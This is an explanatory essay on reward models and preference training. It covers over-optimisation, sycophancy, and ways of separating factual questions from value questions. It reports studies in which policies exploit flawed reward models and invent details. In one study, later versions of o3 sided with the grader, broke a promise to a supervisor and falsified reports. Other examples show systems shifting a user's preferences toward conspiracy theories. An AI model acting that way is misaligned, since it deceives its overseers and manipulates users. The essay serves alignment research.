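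An ordinary reward model's scores don't show whether people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the annotators' combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one and 1.22 when they disagreed. The gap widened to 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on these scores rewards a policy almost as much for satisfying one side of a dispute as for doing what everybody wants. The choice of annotators can also decide which side wins. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent ones reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

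### What optimisation adds

A reward model only ranks answers, and training then changes how often the policy gives each one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*k* × score),

where *k* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistaken opinion to one that corrects it. That makes a gap of 0.5 between the scores. If the original model agreed with the user half the time, the new one agrees 62% of the time when *k* is 1, 88% when *k* is 4 and 99% when *k* is 10. A modest bias among annotators has become something the chatbot does almost every time.

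A few overrated answers can have the same effect even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose every correction scores 1. Of the answers that agree with the user, 99% correctly score 0, but 1% contain a persuasive phrase and wrongly score 5. Agreeing scores only 0.05 on average, so on average the reward model favours corrections. With *k* at 1, training makes the chatbot slightly more honest, as its rate of agreeing falls from 50% to 48%. With *k* at 2, the rate rises to 97%, and nearly all of those answers contain the persuasive phrase.

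Those overrated answers were only 0.5% of the original model's output, so the reward model's average error on that output was just 0.025. In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that this danger is general. For a given set of training data, a small enough average error ensures that the policy will be nearly as good as possible. But for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic sets of data on which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a very bad policy. This remains true when developers penalise the policy for moving away from the original model.

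Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting one large reward model play the part of people. They used its "gold" scores to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then pushed a policy towards high scores on a smaller model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the policy simply picked the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

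*d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The score is highest at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone.

Every label in this experiment agreed with the gold scores, so people's mistakes can't explain the fall. The smaller models went wrong because they had to score answers unlike those in the comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also show that simple random error in the scores would not be enough to cause it. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and vary as much as they do, half of any apparent gain is real, so true quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the answers that score highest. An imperfect reward model can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the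 example of one that adds the same constant to every score.

In newer experiments, true quality often levels off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models, again using larger reward models as the standard of quality. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality. They attribute the plateau to a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because quality dropped more when they loosened the penalty.

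Their results also show that a reward model's accuracy doesn't predict what a policy will learn from it. Two reward models, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, were both 79.8% accurate on new comparisons. Neither could tell true answers from false ones, but the Qwen reward model gave higher scores to answers with confident details, and the Llama one to answers that showed signs of effort. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the trained policies factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

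| Policy | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83% and 95% | 10% and 21% |
| Trained against the Qwen reward model | 97% and 100% | 10% and 10% |
| Trained against the Llama reward model | 17% and 30% | 67% and 98% |

Each cell gives the figure for a Qwen policy and then a Llama policy. The policies trained against the Llama reward model made up less information, but often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed, and neither reward model gave higher rewards for it.

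More comparisons make a reward model harder to exploit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is a limit on how far the policy may move. When data are the bottleneck, doubling the improvement means raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, this curve fitted well, even when random noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both curves mean that each extra comparison helps less and less.

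### Siding with the grader

A policy may also learn to aim for a high score from the *grader*, the process that scores it in training, instead of for what the grader was meant to measure. This is hard to detect because a policy that aims for the score and one that aims for what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows the grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while users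 preferred double ones. For another copy, the documents claimed the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks that their documents said the grader preferred, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents instead put two of those parties in conflict with each other, the results changed much less over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

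Højmark and colleagues then tested the model on a choice that matters more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
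|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The late version often did what it had promised, but apparently only if it predicted that honesty would be rewarded.

The evidence comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have affected the model in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The run was also meant to improve o3's abilities, so it isn't a direct test of training on annotators' preferences. If the same tendency arises in preference training, telling a model what people want won't be enough to correct a mistaken reward. The late version usually did what the grader favored, even after being given documents in which OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

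### Which mistakes can a system correct?

If errors are small everywhere, errors about values have a milder worst case than errors about facts, as the reward term of the simulation lemma shows. But a learned reward model's errors are rarely small everywhere. The model is usually accurate only on average, over the answers it was trained on. In the example of the persuasive phrase, the average error was 0.025, but a single error of 5 determined the learned policy.

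Errors about the world are easier to correct than errors about values. If a system overestimates how often patients relapse, tracking patients can reveal the error. But if it has learned that a cure is worth 5 to someone who values it at 10, medical records will never reveal the error, because the drug will still work as often as the system predicts.

| What went wrong | Would more answers of the same kind correct it? | Would observing the world correct it? |
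|---|---|---|
| The system's model of the dynamics contains a false belief | Not if most people share the belief | Yes, if the system can see the results |
| The reward function contains a false belief, recorded as a preference | Not if most people share the belief | No, unless the system also learns what people believed |
| People make random slips about what they want | Yes | No |
| People share a bias, such as a weakness for flattery | No | No |
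| People want different things | No, because nobody has made a mistake | No |

Shapira and colleagues draw a similar contrast between kinds of reward. If a program that checks answers for correctness still rewards wrong ones, it has a fault that someone can find and repair, but a learned reward that favours flattery may accurately reflect the preferences annotators expressed.

Correcting the reward model then takes new judgements, and the correction may not last. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on numerical scores from a stronger "expert" model. Fresh scores corrected it each time, but the policy was exploiting it again within 200 training steps. Wang, Du and colleagues tried checking some answers during training against their standard of quality and penalising those that the reward model had overrated.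 Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, even when the expected penalty was the same.

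## Which questions should be put to people, and which answered another way?

It is usually best to ask people what they want and to get the facts from measurements, tests or records where these exist. If people are the only source for both kinds of answer and there is time to ask for only one, the better choice depends on how much each answer matters to the decision and how likely it is to be right.

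### What an answer is worth

Suppose a drug works either 20% or 90% of the time, and a cure is worth either 3 or 10 to the patient. All four combinations are equally likely, and the side effects subtract 3, as before. The table shows the value of taking the drug, *p* × *u* − 3. Refusing it is worth 0.

| | Cure worth 3 | Cure worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works 20% of the time | −2.4 | −1 | −1.7 |
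| Drug works 90% of the time | −0.3 | 6 | 2.85 |
| Average | −1.35 | 2.5 | 0.575 |

A doctor who knows nothing more should recommend the drug, because it is worth 0.575 on average. An answer helps only if it changes that recommendation.

- A perfect answer about *p* will be "20%" half the time. The doctor then advises against the drug and saves the patient an average loss of 1.7, so the answer is worth 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85.
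- A perfect answer about *u* will be "3" half the time. This saves an average loss of 1.35, so the answer is worth 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.675.

If answers are always right, the doctor should ask about the fact. Now suppose that answers about the fact are right 70% of the time and answers about the value 87%. After hearing "20%", the doctor should put the drug's value at 0.7 × (−1.7) + 0.3 × 2.85 = −0.335, so the answer is worth half of 0.335, or about 0.17. After hearing "3", the doctor should put it at 0.87 × (−1.35) + 0.13 × 2.5 = −0.85, so that answer is worth half of 0.85, or about 0.42. The doctor should now ask about the value instead, because that question is worth more than twice as much.

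These reliabilities are illustrative. The 87% is close to the stability of people's answers on the divisive kidney questions, but a stable answer isn't necessarily the one a person would keep on reflection. The order also depends on how reliable the source of the fact is. If the doctor can find a source that is right more than about 81% of the time, the question of fact is again worth more. If the source is right less than 63% of the time, its answer is worth nothing, because the doctor should recommend the drug whatever the answer is.

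Whether a patient's answer is useful also depends on what the doctor already knows. If records show that the drug works 90% of the time, a patient who values a cure at 3 loses only 0.3 on average by taking it, while one who values it at 10 gains 6. An answer of "3" that is 87% reliable would then not change the recommendation. If the lower value were 1 instead of 3, the average loss would be 2.1, and the answer would be worth having because it could change the recommendation. This calculation covers only the average benefit, and the patient's right to refuse is a separate matter.

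### Letting tools check the facts

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added automatic checks to a reward model trained on human preferences. A language model decides which checks a request needs. One check looks for evidence on the factual claims that differ between two answers, and another writes and runs short programs to test requirements such as a word limit. The reward is

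λ × preference score + sum of (*w* × result) over all the checks,

where λ and *w* set how much each part counts. The researchers set them all to 1. Averaged over three tests of choosing the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 72.5%. On one test that included factual errors, removing the fact check cut accuracy from 73.1% to 54.0%, which is close to a coin toss.

The fact check relied on information the language model had learned in training. Adding web search lowered the average slightly, to 70.3%. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop.

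Developers can't use a check to choose the weights. Suppose a charming but false answer has a preference score 0.4 higher than a true one, and the fact check, which has weight *w*, gives 1 to the true answer and 0 to the false one. If *w* is 1, the true answer wins by 0.6, but if *w* is 0.3, the false one wins by 0.1. A developer who leaves every weight at 1 has therefore made a value judgement about how much truth matters compared with charm.

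*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI annotators on pairs of long factual answers, one of which had errors inserted. When GPT-4o was told simply to pick the better answer, web search raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. With more detailed instructions, it was right 78% of the time without search and 80% with it, so most of the improvement didn't require outside evidence. Human annotators were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. On code and mathematics, external tools helped in some cases but not others.

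Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that automatic verifiers check only correctness, which is just part of what makes an answer good, while people's preference judgements usually come without explicit criteria. Their method turns people's written comments into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. A developer could then have a fact checker judge accuracy and people judge readability. But a verdict derived from yes-or-no descriptions can differ from the one people would give directly, as Balagopalan and colleagues found with dress codes and school meals.

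### Giving annotators help from AI

Even when people make the final judgement, an AI model can look for mistakes first. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code and tested it on programs in which contractors had inserted bugs. The model caught more of the bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". However, it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

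In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

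The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided people when the verdict was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing only search results and quotations from sources worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others.

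The combined system reached 91.3% when the people checking the difficult sentences had this kind of help. Part of that gain may come from practice, because those people could have taken part in the earlier rounds. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised people who had no help. By then, showing people quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

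### Showing people what happens next

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too optimistic. Suppose a chatbot claims that a drug works nine times in ten, but it actually works one time in five. A patient who values a cure at 10 and puts the drug's downsides at 3 expects 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and rates the advice highly.

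In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome and showing it to the person before asking for a rating, a method they call *hindsight simulation*. In this example, four out of five simulated treatments would fail. The ratings would then reflect an average of 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, and the chatbot would gain nothing by exaggerating.

The simulator predicts the result of each choice without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its reward by distorting the prediction. The simulator can still be wrong. If it assumed the drug worked half the time, taking the drug would look worth 2. But medical records could correct that mistake, because it would be in a model of the dynamics.

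Liang and colleagues trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, then tested them with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants scored −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with cheaper ones scoring higher.

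| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the difference. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice. It is weaker evidence about how well people judge simulated outcomes, because a language model supplied the ratings used in training. The researchers also told participants what to want, so they didn't have to predict their own tastes.

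### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

A system can also learn the facts from data and ask people only to judge imagined behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, ReQueST. It learns the dynamics from recorded behaviour, uses them to generate hypothetical clips, and asks a person to label what happens in each clip as good, unsafe or neutral.

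The choice of clips matters because ordinary situations may not reveal what someone values. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a runaway train that will hit people unless the driver diverts it to another track. If the other track is empty, a driver who wants to save the most lives and one who refuses to cause harm will both divert the train. Their choices can differ only if there are people on both tracks and more of them on the current one. Such cases are rare, so a system that waited for one to occur might never distinguish the two drivers.

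ReQueST looks for clips on which several reward models disagree, clips unlike those already labelled, and clips with very high or very low predicted rewards. The clips with high predictions can expose behaviour that the reward model overrates before a policy learns to exploit it. The system chooses the clip that maximises

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the clip),

where the probability comes from the learned dynamics. A large λ keeps the clips realistic, while a small one allows stranger and possibly more informative ones. Realistic clips worked best in a car-racing game, but unrealistic ones were necessary in a navigation task, which the researchers had designed so that the system would rarely meet a trap during training. In that task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered the trap when deployed, while systems that asked only about real behaviour failed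 75% of the time. The people in these tests were simulated and always gave the correct label.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea with real contractors, in a simulated world where the system had to collect apples without falling off an edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring so that the system could learn the dynamics, and 10 hours rating imagined clips. The trained system collected two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring.

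People spent the 160 hours demonstrating how the world works rather than answering questions about it, and the same dynamics model could be used for other tasks. The 10 hours are less informative about how little human time a system needs to learn people's values, because the contractors were told to base their ratings on the distance to the nearest apple. A system that maximised those ratings would have stood beside an apple forever, confusing means and ends in the way Marklund and colleagues describe. Rahtz and colleagues had to add a programmed bonus for eating the apple.

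### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed dividing the work of government in a similar way. Under Hanson's *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if the market clearly predicted it would increase welfare. Denver's city council and ballistics experts had divided the question of police bullets the same way, though without a market.

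The market would produce two estimates of future welfare for each proposal, one if the policy was adopted and one if it wasn't. Each estimate would come from a separate set of bets, and the organisers would cancel the set whose condition wasn't met. A first estimate of 105 and a second of 100 would favour the policy. People who know little would probably lose money, so they would have a reason to stay out.

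On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines information badly, and that he wants to change how it does this but not how it combines values. Futarchy would therefore keep the problems of voting, such as majorities with weak preferences outvoting minorities with strong ones.

The economist Tyler Cowen said he would bet against futarchy, because he doesn't think values and beliefs separate so easily. This objection matters most for the welfare measure. Hanson suggests that the measure could include health, leisure, happiness and inequality as well as national income, but someone has to decide how to measure and weight each one. Anything left out would have no effect on which policies passed.

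The factual half has problems too. Hanson points out that racetrack odds improve on experts' predictions and orange juice prices improve on official weather forecasts. The outcomes in these markets are known soon and often, while a law's effects on national welfare may take decades to appear. Conditional bets also don't isolate the effect of the policy, a weakness Alexander points out in conditional forecasts. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) considers 33 design issues and proposes a more specific version in response.

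### Why researchers test on facts first

It is hard to test whether a method helps people make better value judgements, because there are no known correct answers to check them against. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, discuss this problem for *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. They want to use debate on questions that nobody can otherwise answer, but then nobody could tell whether it had worked. They therefore propose starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't.

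In one such test, two people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won in informal play. In a debate between computer scientists, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert hadn't noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert.

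If a method failed on questions of fact, that would be strong evidence against using it for values, since a debater who can mislead a judge about a picture can probably mislead one about a drug's side effects. Success is weaker evidence in the method's favor. The honest debater wins the picture game by committing the liar to a detail that the judge can check, and an argument about whether independence matters more than freedom from pain may contain no such detail. Irving and Askell leave open whether skill at judging carries over between subjects. They suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, so that a good judge reaches better answers while a prejudiced one becomes more prejudiced.

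Answers to some value questions can be partly checked. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which researchers sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers. The applicant's name affected the chance of a reply, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have hired, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could test whether a debate makes judges less likely to be influenced by the name.

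### When the source of the facts changes what people want

The main objection to separating facts from values is that whoever supplies the facts can influence the values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the reward function of the person they serve. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. Over ten steps, the system can collect a total reward of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by changing what Bob believes and likes.

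Using only Bob's original ratings would prevent this, but it can also hold people to views they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial opinions might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's changing reward functions should count. Each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

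Asking about beliefs separately would partly solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues treat beliefs, preferences and emotions as a single "cognitive state", so when a false belief changes Bob's ratings, they count this as a new reward function. If Bob wanted accurate news all along, showing him that the theories are false might restore his old ratings. But a source can influence people without saying anything false. A doctor who describes every side effect in detail and covers recovery in one sentence may state *p* correctly and still leave the patient valuing a cure at 3 instead of 10.

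Asking people what they want before giving them the facts reduces this influence but can't remove it, because people often construct their preferences as they answer, and some facts should change what they want. A patient who talks to people living with the side effects may have good reason to revise the 3 they assigned to those effects.

Another safeguard is to get evidence from a source that gains nothing from the person's answer, such as a simulator that isn't trained on their approval. Showing people the evidence without a verdict also leaves more of the judgement to them. Developers can train a system to plan less far ahead, which reduces its incentive to change people gradually, but Carroll and colleagues found that this can create other incentives to influence them.

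Separating the questions doesn't protect people's values from influence, as the objection says. But mixed questions are at least as vulnerable, because someone who judges advice unaided often has to get the facts from the advice itself. In the shopping study, people were satisfied with misleading advice until they learned whether the product met their requirement.

### How far AI can supply the facts in late 2026

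AI systems are now a better default than unaided annotators for many facts that someone can check. The fact checker that Jain and colleagues tested in 2025 was already more accurate than a typical paid rater, and by late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters on standard questions. These systems are less reliable on conditional questions, which matter for any decision.

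| Question about a treatment | Best source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited study support this claim? | AI, with quotations from the study | People read the passages where the AI is unsure |
| How often has the drug worked in trials? | Medical records or published results, which AI can help to find | Compare with the original figures |
| Will regulators approve it this year? | AI or a pool of good forecasters | Score the forecasts when the answer is known |
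| Would it work better than the alternative for patients like this one? | A randomised trial, with AI forecasts as a weaker substitute | Repeat the trial or follow more patients |
| What does this patient believe about the drug? | The patient | Compare with their choices in bets about it |
| How much is a cure worth to this patient? | The patient | Ask in another form and after reflection |

An AI with high average accuracy still needs checking if its errors are hard to notice. Jain and colleagues could send difficult sentences to people because their AI's confidence closely matched its accuracy. If it had been equally confident about its mistakes, its confidence wouldn't have shown which sentences to send. The researchers also warn that future systems might deliberately sabotage their own ratings. People therefore need to check some confident answers as well as the doubtful ones.

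Jain and colleagues describe people as "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. This is reasonable if it means that evidence about what people want has to come from people, but too strong if it means that whatever a person says is right, since people contradict themselves and regret choices. An AI system may learn to predict people's answers well enough to ask fewer questions, but someone still has to compare the predictions with what people say.

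When neither people nor AI can answer a question reliably, Irving and Askell suggest that a system should admit its uncertainty and either take no action or leave the question for further deliberation. They expect inaction to be safe in most cases, though not always best. The patient at the start of this section, for example, would give up an average benefit of 0.575 by refusing the drug while waiting for better answers.
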